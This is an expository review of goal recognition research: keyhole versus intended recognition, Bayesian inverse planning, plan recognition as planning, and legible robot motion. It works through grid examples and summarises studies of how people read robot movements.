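# Keyhole and Intended Recognition: Inferring Goals from People Who Are Unaware and from People Who Want to Be Understood

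## Recognising the goals of an unaware person and of one who wants to be understood

Goal recognition means working out what someone is trying to achieve from their actions. People do it all day, mostly without noticing, as when a driver guesses that the car ahead is looking for a parking space. Computer scientists have been trying to get machines to do it since the 1970s. In *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, Pereira (2020) lists crime detection, care of the elderly, teaching and traffic monitoring among the uses of goal recognition.

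How an observer should infer a person's goals depends a good deal on whether the person is trying to make them clear. Someone roasting a chicken alone does whatever gets it cooked and skips any step whose result she can judge by eye or smell. If a friend is there to learn, she does most of the same things, but she also holds up the thermometer or cuts into the thigh so that he can see the juices run clear, though neither step helps cook the chicken. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho et al., 2016) models this contrast mathematically. In the model, a person who is showing will sometimes act in ways that would be inefficient for someone merely doing the task.

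The actor is the person whose goal is being inferred, and the observer is the person or machine inferring it. Masters and Vered (2021) use these terms in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions in goal-recognition research. An actor is "doing" when she acts only to reach her goal, and "showing" when she also wants her actions to reveal it to an observer.

### Goals and plans

Goal recognition is closely related to plan recognition, in which the observer tries to infer the actor's steps as well as the goal. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. In *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) identify at least three problems that have been called plan recognition. Activity recognition labels noisy sensor data, for instance by marking the passes and throw-ins in a video of a football match. Goal recognition identifies the goal that the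 actions serve. Plan recognition proper returns a structure that can include the steps the actor has finished, the steps still to come and, traditionally, the goal behind them. An observer who knows the plan generally knows the goal too, but Masters and Vered point out that an observer can know the goal without knowing the plan, as when someone knows where a traveller is heading but not the route.

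Whether or not the actor wants to be understood, the observer has to assume something about them, because actions alone seldom show what the goal is. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, gives the example of a man who gets a gun, perhaps to go hunting or to rob a bank, and then goes to a bank. It is logically possible that he is cashing a cheque on his way to a hunting trip, but most people would conclude that he is going to rob the bank. Kautz's theory reaches the same conclusion by assuming that all the observed actions belong to one plan unless there is reason to think otherwise. Of the plans Kautz lists, only robbery includes both actions. The man has not arranged his actions to help an observer tell which goal he has.

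### Keyhole, intended and obstructed recognition

Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen named the two situations in 1981 while working on question-answering systems. Their chapter *Beyond question answering*, printed in 1982, starts from the fact that users expect such systems to respond to goals they have not stated. For example, someone who asks a station clerk when the next train leaves usually wants to catch it.

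Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999) report in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* that in keyhole recognition the observer simply watches the actor's normal behaviour, as if through a keyhole, while in intended recognition the actor cooperates and acts with the intent that the observer understand. For Kautz, recognition is intended when the observer can assume that the actor is deliberately structuring his activities to make his intentions clear. Kautz thus describes what the observer may assume about the actor, whereas Goldman and colleagues describe the actor. The two descriptions usually apply to the same cases, which is probably why the difference has attracted little attention.

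In intended recognition, the actor supplies more information than in keyhole recognition, but the observer has to interpret it, so the problem is not necessarily easier. Waern and Stenborg (1995) note in *A Simplistic Approach to Keyhole Plan Recognition* that the observing system must know something about the actor's language and about what the actor knows. Sometimes it must also reason about how competent the actor thinks it is, since the actor will have tailored the help to that judgement.

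A missing step is stronger evidence of a person's goal when that person wants to be understood. Goldman and colleagues imagine an astronaut who opens a panel and starts a generator, which fits a plan to raise the power supply and a plan to make more oxygen equally well. As time passes and she does not start the oxygen unit, the observer should lean towards power. For a keyhole observer, the missing step is evidence only because an astronaut who wanted oxygen would probably have started the unit by now. If she were showing someone a procedure, the omission would carry more weight, because she would have left the step out knowing that somebody was trying to learn from her.

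Later authors added the case of an actor who knows about the observer and works against it. Waern and Stenborg call this obstructed recognition. They report that most researchers avoided it because they thought it offered too little information and imposed too many constraints to be worth studying. Pereira uses the same name, Mirsky and colleagues call it adversarial, and Masters and Vered call it deceptive, a term that covers both hiding one's goal and faking a different one. Interest has grown since 1995, and some planning methods now choose routes that hide their destination for as long as possible. These methods commonly assume a "naïve" observer, who always believes it is doing keyhole recognition.

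### Whether a keyhole actor must be unaware

Researchers disagree about what "keyhole" recognition requires. Albrecht and Stone's survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018) uses the term for methods that assume the actor does not know about the observer. By their count, these were the vast majority of plan-recognition methods at the time. Pereira defines the term the same way, but in a footnote also includes actors who know they are being watched and do not care. Waern and Stenborg had already written "unaware of or indifferent to", and Mirsky and colleagues say much the same. Masters and Vered write "unaware of, or unaffected by". Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues cite that phrase in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) but change "or" to "and".

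If keyhole recognition strictly required the actor to be unaware of the observer, it would cover only something like spying. It would exclude a nurse who knows there are cameras on the ward, even if she does nothing differently because of them. But the inference only requires that she do what she would have done anyway. Unawareness ensures this, because an actor cannot adapt to an observer she does not know about, and indifference ensures it just as well. Although Zhang and colleagues use stricter wording, they spell out the assumption as independence, meaning that the actor's choices do not depend on what the observer does. That seems the better test, and it makes keyhole recognition the inference of a goal from an actor who does not adapt her behaviour to being watched.

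Some people fit none of the categories well. A driver who slows down because a police car is behind her is responding to an observer, but she is not trying to communicate or conceal her destination.

*Planning and plan recognition*, an undated text, bases a different version of the distinction on beliefs. Recognition is intended when both parties believe that the observer is watching, and keyhole when the observer does not believe that the actor believes this. An actor who counts on the observer's help may begin something she could not finish alone, while a keyhole observer should consider only goals that the actor could pursue unaided. Suppose a woman looks up at a jar on a high shelf. A keyhole observer would sensibly guess that she will fetch a chair. If she knows that a tall colleague is watching, she may be asking him to get it down.

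### Two questions inside one word

The colleague can be wrong about whether she is trying to show him her goal. She may not have noticed him, or she may have been hinting for some time while he thought she was just looking at the shelf. The word "intended" obscures this possibility because it covers both whether the actor is trying to show her goal and whether the observer assumes she is. Masters and Vered explicitly define keyhole, intended and deceptive recognition from the observer's point of view, which allows for the actor doing something other than what the observer assumes.

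Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, separate the two questions in a study of robots that learn from people. To adapt their terms slightly, a literal observer assumes that the actor is only pursuing her goal, while a pragmatic observer assumes that she is also trying to show it, and so draws further conclusions from what she chose and what she left out.

In their example, a robot must work out whether it may walk on some grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed, and it watches one person cross. If the grass is allowed, a person who is doing is equally likely to take either surface, while a person who is showing always takes the grass to make that clear. Suppose the person takes the pavement. A literal observer who started at even odds reasons that a walker would do this every time if the grass were forbidden and half the time if it were allowed, so the chance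 that it is allowed drops to one in three. A pragmatic observer reasons that anyone who wanted to show that the grass was allowed would have walked on it, and concludes that it is forbidden. Which observer reasoned well depends on whether the walker was doing or showing. The table shows the same walk along the pavement under all four combinations.

| | Literal observer (assumes doing) | Pragmatic observer (assumes showing) |
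|---|---|---|
| **Actor is doing** | Keyhole recognition. A walker takes the pavement out of habit. The observer suspects that the grass may be off limits and leaves the question open. | Over-reading. The same walker takes the pavement out of habit. The observer concludes that the grass is forbidden, though she never gave it a thought. |
| **Actor is showing** | The usual case of legible motion. A guide keeps to the pavement to teach that the grass is off limits. The observer gets the right idea but holds it too weakly. | Full intended recognition. The guide keeps to the pavement for the same reason. The observer concludes that the grass is forbidden, and is right. |

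Showing can work well on a literal observer. Milli and Dragan define their pedagogic person as someone who chooses actions that will inform a literal robot. If the grass had been allowed, the guide would have walked across it, and even a literal observer would have understood the whole message, because a person who is simply doing has no reason to walk on forbidden grass. Legible motion, from which an observer can infer the goal quickly and confidently, usually also involves showing something to a literal observer. A robot arm reaching for the left of two cups may swing further left than it needs to, so that the person across the table can tell sooner which cup it is reaching for. She interprets the movement as she would any other reach, and need not know that the extra swing is for her benefit.

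People also make the opposite mistake of over-reading each other. For example, a guest whose host puts out only tea may decide that the host disapproves of coffee. The table would need another row for an actor who obstructs recognition. It could also have more columns, since an actor may adapt to a pragmatic observer, who may in turn allow for that, and so on, but it shows the two levels that Milli and Dragan name.

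### When the observer works for the actor

The mismatched combinations matter most when the observer is a machine acting for the person it watches, its principal. Engineers find it hard to specify exactly what such a machine should aim at. Milli and Dragan describe research that responds to this difficulty by having the machine infer its objective from how people demonstrate a task, choose between alternatives, or correct its attempts.

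In these cases, the machine often infers more than a single goal. Researchers usually represent what it infers as a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions according to what the actor wants. In the park, the observer already knew the destination and had to infer whether stepping on grass loses points.

To infer a reward function from behaviour, the machine also needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want, and the standard one is noisy rationality. Under this assumption the actor usually takes efficient actions, and the probability of an action falls exponentially as its cost rises. If she is half as likely to take a route one minute longer than the best one, she is a quarter as likely to take a route two minutes longer. Allowing for noise keeps an observer from ruling out a goal because of one wasted step, but it does not help much when the observer has the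 costs wrong. Masters and Vered note that observers normally judge an actor's efficiency by their own model of the costs, so a woman who walks round the block to avoid a dog can look irrational to anyone who does not know about the dog.

Noisy rationality, used in this way, describes someone who is carrying out a task without trying to communicate anything. That is a reasonable assumption for a car that learns from recordings of people driving to work. It is less reasonable when the person knows that the machine is learning from her, because she may take a detour to make her goal clear. A machine that expects only efficient behaviour with occasional mistakes will interpret the detour as a mistake or as a preference for the longer road.

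A machine would also go wrong if it assumed that its user always meant her actions to tell it something. Waern and Stenborg wanted to build a filter for online news that would learn a reader's interests from how she read. They watched five people use a news reader, two thinking aloud and three in silence, and expected that spending a long time on an article, or going back and forth in it, would signal interest. Several readers did this when a promising headline led to a cryptic text and they could not tell whether the article was worth their time. In every case observed, they decided it was not. The sample is very small, and Waern and Stenborg call the work a prestudy, but their explanation is plausible. They suggest that a user treats the software as a tool and does not consider whether it ought to know what she is doing. A filter that took her lingering as a message would therefore misread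 it. If she marks an article as interesting so that the filter will bring her more like it, she does mean to tell it something, and the filter may receive both kinds of evidence in the same session.

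## How a passive observer infers a goal

Methods for interpreting people who want to be understood mostly build on the calculation for people who do not, so the passive case comes first. A passive observer watches without affecting what the actor does. To infer the goal, the observer needs a list of goals the actor might have, a probability for each goal before she acts (the prior), and a cost for every action.

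For each goal on the list, the observer works out how much effort the actor would have wasted if that were her goal. It adds the cost of the steps she has taken to the cost of the cheapest way to finish from where she is, then subtracts the cost of the cheapest route from the start. If the result is zero, she has done nothing that someone with that goal would avoid. Noisy rationality turns this extra cost into a likelihood, the probability of seeing these actions if this were the goal:

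likelihood of the actions, given the goal ∝ e^(−β × extra cost)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) is the noise parameter. With a large β, one wasted step nearly rules a goal out. With β near zero, every goal keeps roughly its prior probability whatever the actor does. Bayes' rule then brings in the prior:

probability of the goal, given the actions ∝ likelihood × prior

The observer does this for every goal and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

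### Two goals on a grid

Suppose an actor starts at (0,0) and moves one unit up, down, left or right at each step, losing one unit of utility per step. She wants to reach either A at (2,4) or B at (−2,4), each six steps away. The observer thinks the two goals are equally likely, and β is 1.

| Steps seen so far | Extra steps if she wants A | Extra steps if she wants B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
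| Two up | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One right | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Two right | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |

If she takes two steps up, she is four steps from either goal. Both goals still take six steps in all, so the odds stay even. If she instead takes two steps right, she is four steps from A but eight from B, so reaching B would take ten steps in all instead of six. The likelihood for B drops to e^−4, or about 0.018, times the likelihood for A, and the probability of A is 1/(1 + 0.018), about 0.98.

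Going up first and going right first are equally short ways to A. An actor who only wants to reach A has no reason to prefer either route. If she walks all the way up before turning, the observer stays at even odds until her fifth step.

The steps an actor has already taken add the same amount to her route whichever goal she has, so they cancel out when the observer compares goals. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, prove that for route-finding the ranking of the goals depends only on where the actor started and where she is now. In their example of airport surveillance, a system judging which gate a traveller is heading for needs the door he came in by and his current position, and can ignore his trips for coffee and a newspaper. It would also ignore a loop he walked deliberately to communicate something.

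### Testing the calculation on people

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) asked whether people infer goals in this way. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and inverse planning works back from the actions to the goal. Their version applies the noise to each move, so the actor is more likely to choose a move the better it serves her goal.

In their first experiment, sixteen people watched films of a dot crossing a simple maze with three marked goals. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens. The film paused at various points, and participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall that had an open gap, people lowered their rating of the goal directly beyond the gap, since an alien heading there would have gone through it.

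A model in which the alien's goal could change along the way correlated with these ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. But a simple rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. Most of the mazes could not distinguish inverse planning from this rule. The difference between them came from a few trials in which the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not.

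The later experiments separate the models better. Another sixteen people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had in mind at an earlier moment. The fixed-goal model fell to 0.57, while the changing-goal model reached 0.95 and the crude rule 0.91. Then 23 people saw one or more routes, some with a consistent detour, and predicted the alien's route from a new starting point. A model that allowed for a stop on the way reached 0.96, while the changing-goal model and the crude rule both reached only 0.54. So the general form of the calculation does well, but the kind of goal people have in mind seems to depend on what they are asked.

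The mazes were small, and the instructions told participants that the dots had goals. The dots also had no audience, so the experiments are good evidence about how people interpret someone who is simply acting, but provide little evidence about how they interpret someone who is trying to show them something.

### Plan recognition as planning

Researchers in AI planning arrived at much the same idea independently. Earlier recognisers usually matched actions against a hand-written library of plans. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds a low-cost sequence of actions for reaching a goal. For each candidate goal, the planner finds the cost of the best plan and the cost of the best plan that includes the actions the observer has seen. The method keeps only the goals for which the two costs are equal.

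In one test, an actor stacked lettered blocks to spell one of about twenty words. After the observer had seen a tenth of the actions, about ten words remained possible on average. About two remained after half the actions, and just over one after the whole plan.

A single unnecessary step makes this filter discard the true goal. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner replaced it with probabilities in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. In their example, a walker takes a wandering path that fits no shortest route to any of six goals, so the 2009 method would have discarded all six. The 2010 method updates its probabilities as the walker moves and settles on the goal the walker reaches.

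The calculation in the grid example follows a suggestion at the end of the 2009 paper to weight each goal by how much the observed actions lengthen the best plan for reaching it. On the grid, the 2010 formula instead compares the shortest plan that includes the observed actions with the shortest plan that does not. After two steps right, it gives A a probability of about 0.97, because A has an equally short route without those steps, so the formula assumes that someone heading there has an even chance of taking them.

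The two versions differ more when a goal has only one best route. Suppose we add a goal M at (0,4), straight ahead of the actor, and she takes two steps up. By the simpler calculation, all three goals are still equally likely, since her steps haven't lengthened the trip to any of them. The 2010 formula gives M 0.47 and the others 0.27 each, because the only best route to M starts with those steps, while some best routes to the other goals don't. Masters and Sardina prove that the two measures of extra cost agree unless every best route to a goal includes the observed steps, as with M.

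Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 method on six kinds of problem, including a cook in a kitchen and an intruder in a computer network. Once the observer had seen half the actions, the exact version always ranked the true goal top, sometimes in a tie. However, the actions came from computer-generated plans, which were optimal in four of the six kinds of problem. The tests therefore show that the method can infer the goal of an actor who behaves as the method assumes, but not that it can infer a person's goal. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) reverses the idea and uses goal recognition to speed up planning. Its planner favours partial plans that an imagined observer would judge to be heading for the goal.

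### What the calculation assumes about the actor

The calculation assumes that the observer knows what the actor is trying to minimize, that her goal is among those the observer considers, and that she gains nothing from being understood.

Recognisers can be much less accurate when their cost estimates are wrong. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested an existing recogniser with a hand-written model of how things move. It picked the right goal 81% of the time in a simple simulation and 31% for pedestrians at real intersections. Their own system learns from recorded trajectories how people move towards each goal, then applies Bayes' rule as before. It was right 66% of the time on the same pedestrians.

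Their results at roundabouts show why an observer should sometimes stay undecided. Cars bound for different exits follow the same arc for most of the way, just as the actor on the grid may walk straight up whether she wants A or B. A neural network they trained only to predict the exit gave a wrong exit a probability of at least 92% in 48% of the moments tested, while their system did so in 14%.

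A system that learns from data doesn't need a list of costs, but its assumptions then depend on the people in the data. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, found that neural networks beat the cost-based method on five artificial benchmarks. A network trained only on people who were pursuing a goal, without trying to show it to anyone, will presumably interpret everyone's actions that way.

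Recent work mostly still assumes that the true goal is on the list. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) defines the list as exhaustive and its goals as mutually exclusive. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), which gives the problem to language models, also uses a finite list that contains the true goal.

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, even when none of them fits the actions well. Suppose the actor on the grid is going to a shop at (6,0) that the observer doesn't know about. After she takes two steps right, the probability of A is 0.98. When she reaches the shop, four columns past A, it is still 0.98, because each further step lengthened her total route to A and to B by the same amount. The raw likelihood of A has fallen to e^−8, about 0.0003, but this drop disappears when the likelihoods are divided by their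 total.

*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proposes a formula that lowers the observer's confidence when the actor's behaviour looks inefficient. Anschel and Keren report that their system becomes less certain when the true goal is missing from the list, whereas the system with the hand-written model settles on a wrong one.

They also explicitly state the keyhole assumption. It is reasonable for their pedestrians, who were recorded by a drone, but less so for a self-driving car that uses the same method at a crossing, where pedestrians can see the car and may want it to know they are about to cross.

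### When the actor knows that she is being read

An observer with the right action costs and the right list of possible goals can still infer the wrong goal if the actor knows she is being observed. She may care what the observer concludes, and her choice of route then depends partly on what she expects the observer to infer from it.

If she wants the observer to know that her goal is A, she can make her walk stronger evidence by going right first. This adds no steps, since both routes take six, and the observer reaches 0.98 after two steps instead of waiting until the end of the walk. The observer's conclusion is correct and, if anything, too cautious, because someone who only wanted to reach A might have gone either way, while someone trying to point out A would go right at once. An observer who knew she was trying to point it out could be nearly sure after one step. Robot designers have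 turned this kind of choice into a score for legible motion.

The same wish can also distort the evidence. Suppose she takes a third step right, beyond A's column, to make clear that she does not want B. If the observer's list contains only A and B, the extra step doesn't change their probabilities, because it adds two steps to her route to either goal. But suppose the list also includes a goal C at (4,4), which she has not thought of. Her three steps lie on a shortest route to C, so the observer wrongly favors C, giving it a probability of 0.88 and A only 0.12. The confidence-lowering formula of Masters and Sardina might reduce this error, but it would also tend to lower the observer's confidence when an actor exaggerates to be clear.

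An actor who wants to mislead can exploit the calculation. If she wants B, she can take two steps right, which leaves the observer 98% sure that she wants A and adds four steps to her route. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) drops the keyhole assumption, but only for actors who hide their goals. It points out that the classical methods assume near-optimal behaviour, usually treat each encounter separately, and do not adapt to an opponent they meet repeatedly. Its experiments therefore use a neural network that learns as the observer.

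### Observers that act

Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that the observer only watches. In active goal recognition, the observer acts to find out the goal sooner. Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to Amato and Baisero in 2019, whose observer also has its own task to complete, and to Shvo and McIlraith in 2020, whose observer gathers evidence to eliminate candidate goals.

Where the observer looks matters a great deal. If the observer could place only one sensor, (0,1) would be a poor spot, because actors bound for A and for B pass through it equally often. A sensor at (2,2) would be much better. If it goes off, A is very likely, and if it doesn't, B becomes somewhat more likely.

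Zhang and colleagues have the observer track where the actor might be and what she might want, then simulate many possible continuations to choose its next move. In their grid tests, this method clearly beat passive recognition, and its general search did about as well as a strong strategy written specifically for the grid.

They also describe work from 2021 by Gall, Ruml and Keren, in which the observer changes the environment so that the actor has to reveal her goal earlier. On the grid, an obstacle at (0,1) would force her to turn left or right on her first step. The observer would then be 88% sure of her goal, even though she didn't mean to communicate it.

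Even so, Zhang and colleagues keep the keyhole assumption and leave actors who respond to the observer for future work. The assumption is harder to defend when the observer moves. If a household robot drives around the kitchen counter to see which drawer someone is reaching for, that person will probably notice and may well stop and point.

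## How a robot plans motion that shows its goal

When a robot works beside a person, the person is often the one inferring the goal. Someone clearing a table with a robot needs to know which object its arm is reaching for, so that he can pick up a different one. Standard planning software looks for any path that reaches the goal without a collision, which does little to help him. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa proposed that a robot should also take account of what the person watching will infer. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa combined this proposal with a method for planning such motion and tested both on people.

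### Predictable and legible motion

People who work together infer each other's goals from their actions and predict each other's actions from their goals. A man who sees his partner pouring coffee beans into a grinder infers that she wants coffee. If he already knows that she wants coffee, he expects her to pour beans into the grinder. Legible motion makes the goal easier to infer, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

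Predictable motion is not always legible, though roboticists had tended to assume it would be. When two cups stand close together, an observer expects a straight reach, but it hardly shows him which cup the robot is reaching for. A wide swing, which he would not expect, shows him sooner. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting. People write more clearly in a note for someone else than in a diary, where a friend who opened it would expect a scrawl.

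Predictability and legibility depend on the same cost function, which assigns lower costs to movements the observer considers more efficient. The most predictable path to a goal has the lowest cost, and predictability falls exponentially as cost rises. For legibility, the observer infers the goal using the calculation from the previous section, which makes him a literal observer.

A path is predictable if it is probable given the goal, and legible if the goal is probable given the path. A predictable path may not be legible if it would also be a good way to reach another goal.

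### The legibility score

Dragan and Srinivasa score a path by the probability that the observer gives to the true goal at each moment, averaged with more weight on the early part:

legibility = Σ (probability of the true goal after step t × weight of step t) ÷ Σ (weight of step t)

For continuous movement, integrals replace the sums. One suggested weight is the time remaining, which for a path of six steps gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The last step has zero weight because the robot has arrived by then and its goal is obvious.

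The table shows the scores for two of the shortest routes to A on the grid from the previous section, where the observer initially considers A and B equally likely.

| Step | Weight | Probability of A, going right first | Probability of A, going up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
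| **Legibility score** | | **0.95** | **0.53** |

The two routes are equally predictable because both take six steps. Going up first scores barely above the observer's initial even odds. The score depends a good deal on timing. An actor who takes one step up before both steps right scores 0.79.

The grid is an unusual case because the legible route is also one of the shortest. In open space there is usually only one most efficient path, so a robot has to take a longer one to be more legible.

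### Finding a legible path

An arm can take infinitely many paths, so a program cannot score them all. Dragan and Srinivasa start from the most predictable path and improve it in small steps, a procedure called gradient ascent. They represent the path as a string of points. In each round, the program calculates how moving each point slightly would change the score, then shifts the points in the direction that raises the score. It spreads each shift over the neighbouring points to keep the path smooth.

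Their main example uses squared speed, added up over the movement, as the cost. The cheapest movement is then a straight line at a steady speed, and the cost of finishing grows with the square of the distance left. With two goals, the push on each point reduces to a simple form:

push on a point ∝ weight × p × (1 − p) × (position of true goal − position of other goal)

Here p is the probability of the true goal at that point. The last term is the direction from the other goal towards the true one, so every point moves that way. The push is strongest where the observer is undecided, since p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.02 when p is 0.98. The weight also makes the push stronger early in the motion. The path therefore bulges away from the other goal and then curves back to the true one.

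In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan points out that nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate. Exaggeration is a standard technique in animation, and people also use it when they show actions to learners, but the robot's exaggeration resulted from the mathematics.

The path has to bulge further when the goals are closer together. If three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the most legible path is the predictable one, because leaning to either side would suggest one of the other objects. A legible path may also pass closer to an obstacle than people expect. The planning procedure can settle on a path that is better than similar paths but not the best available.

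### A cap on exaggeration

The factor p × (1 − p) shrinks as the observer becomes surer, but it never reaches zero, so with squared costs the program can always raise the score by bending the path further. If the goals lie two units to either side of the middle, the squared distances to them from a point x units to the right differ by 8x, which grows without limit. The score approaches 1 while the arm takes an enormous detour. This does not happen on the grid, because a third step right leaves the odds unchanged.

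A person watching would probably not become more and more certain of the robot's goal. They might decide that the robot was broken or going somewhere else. The model doesn't account for either possibility, just as it didn't account for the unlisted shop on the grid.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with the problem by capping the cost of the path. They call the set of paths under the cap a "trust region" because they trust the model of the observer there. Once the path reaches the cap, the program removes the part of each change that would raise the cost and keeps the rest. They acknowledge in the 2014 paper that this does not repair the model. The robot's designer must also find out how high the cap should be.

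### Testing the motion on viewers

For the first test, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of an actor reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The actor was a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human with the head out of frame. Each made a predictable movement in one video and a legible one in another. Some participants drew the movement they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

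The results mostly matched the theory. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, viewers of legible motion averaged 6.75 and viewers of predictable motion 5.73, while random guessing would have earned about 2.5. Predictable motion matched viewers' expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the type of motion explaining about 2% of the variation in each measure.

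Contrary to the prediction, HERB's legible motion matched people's expectations at least as well as its predictable motion did. To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. Two expected it to reach in from the side, one because the hand was so big that it might otherwise knock over the other object, and one because a robot would be more careful than a human. The third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, the fourth to grasp from above, and the fifth to push against the other object for support.

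The robot had in effect planned for an observer who did not exist. Legible motion has the same problem, since the planner uses the same cost function for it. Yet viewers did infer HERB's goal sooner from the legible motion. Perhaps a hand that swings to the right suggests the right-hand object under most ideas of what is efficient.

A second study tested the cap, using only the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 320 people and analysed the answers of 297. Each person saw either the most predictable path or one of six paths with caps from 10 to 320, in the units of the cost function. Legibility rose up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off, although they had expected it to fall. One possible reason is that viewers who saw the path with the highest cap stopped the video either almost at once or near the end, so the score could miss any confusion in between.

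They therefore ran a follow-up in which 90 people watched only the first half of a path and then named the goal. People who saw the path with a cap of 40 were right more often, and were more confident, than people who saw the most predictable path or the path with a cap of 320. Those who saw the 320 path were also more likely to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa designed this test after the first had disappointed them, but the results showed the confusion that the cap is supposed to prevent.

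### Making tea with a robot

In both studies, people only had to watch. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person gathered the ingredients that went with that colour, so they could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for. Each person worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which came from a standard planner that only avoids collisions. All the movements took the same time. The main test was the third of four orders, when the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot.

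People identified the correct cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. The gain in total task time was not statistically significant. In the videos, some people identified the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Legible motion gave no advantage on the first order, where the cups were far apart. Twelve people preferred legible motion overall.

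Participants also rated the robot on a scale that went up to 7. They found its goal easier to predict when it moved legibly, with a mean rating of 6.61 against 6 for predictable motion. But their ratings of its ability to reason about how to make prediction easier for them barely differed, at 5.27 for legible motion and 5.11 for predictable motion. Legible motion therefore seems able to help people who do not recognise it as communication, as one would expect of motion planned for a literal observer. The evidence is modest, since it comes from a questionnaire given to 18 people. Some participants did notice that the motion was communicative, and one compared the start of the legible reach to pointing.

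Some people saw intentions in the functional motion that the robot didn't have. They described it as searching, playing on purpose or following its own agenda, and one said it had tricked them. But the planner had built the path by connecting randomly sampled positions, and the researchers had picked the least legible path from a small set.

People also tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they would have expected, although it was less efficient than the predictable motion. To check this, Dragan and colleagues showed videos to 16 other people online, who did not have to work out the goal. These viewers picked the predictable motion as the expected one about 70% of the time. It seems that people who find a movement easy to work with come to think they would have expected it.

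### Crowded tables and learned motion

Most tests of legible motion have involved only a few objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robots reach for one of five objects in a row, and then for one of twenty on a cluttered table. They compared an established legible planner with their own, in which the target attracts the hand and the other objects repel it. The planners did about equally well with five objects, but the new one did significantly better with twenty. So a planner's results with a few objects may not predict how well it will do in a workshop or a kitchen.

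More recent systems learn legible motion from examples instead of optimising each path. Several use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into something like their training data by removing a little noise at a time. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) aimed to let users adjust a robot's legibility, since efficient motion may be better when the robot is in a hurry and ambiguous motion may be better when it faces an opponent. They generated varied curved paths, ranked them by a legibility score and converted the ranks to labels from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). They trained one diffusion model to produce an eight-point path for any label and a second to turn that path into arm movements.

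In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, the motion became smoothly more legible as the label increased. At the most legible setting, the system kept away from the wrong block about as well as an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser. In two dimensions, with the red block as the target, the system scored 1.96 on a distance measure, Legibility Diffuser scored 1.97, and an ordinary diffusion model scored 1.54.

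Shi and colleagues call the label 0 maximally predictable, which is questionable because the label means only that about half the paths in the set are more legible. A path in the middle of that ranking need not be the most direct one. Their model of the observer also uses only the hand's distance to each block. For two goals equally far from the start, the resulting odds have the same form as the squared cost, so the model would favour the same runaway detours. Presumably the system avoids them because the training paths stay within fixed bounds.

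A robot can also decide when to exaggerate its motion. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) adds two small networks to a trained diffusion model, which is left unchanged. One network is trained on the most legible fifth of 200 demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. The robot computes an ellipse around the way to its goal. If another possible goal falls inside the ellipse, the robot uses the legible network; otherwise, it uses the efficient one.

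They scored the results with a measure that gives more weight to distance from the wrong goal when the goals are close together and to efficiency when they are far apart. In simulated reaching with an ambiguous layout, their system scored 0.58, Legibility Diffuser 0.61 and the unmodified model 0.52. With a clear layout, their system scored 0.74, Legibility Diffuser 0.43 and the unmodified model 0.61. Their system's lead on clear layouts is not surprising, because it makes the same switch that the measure rewards. The gap still shows how much efficiency a robot loses by exaggerating all the time.

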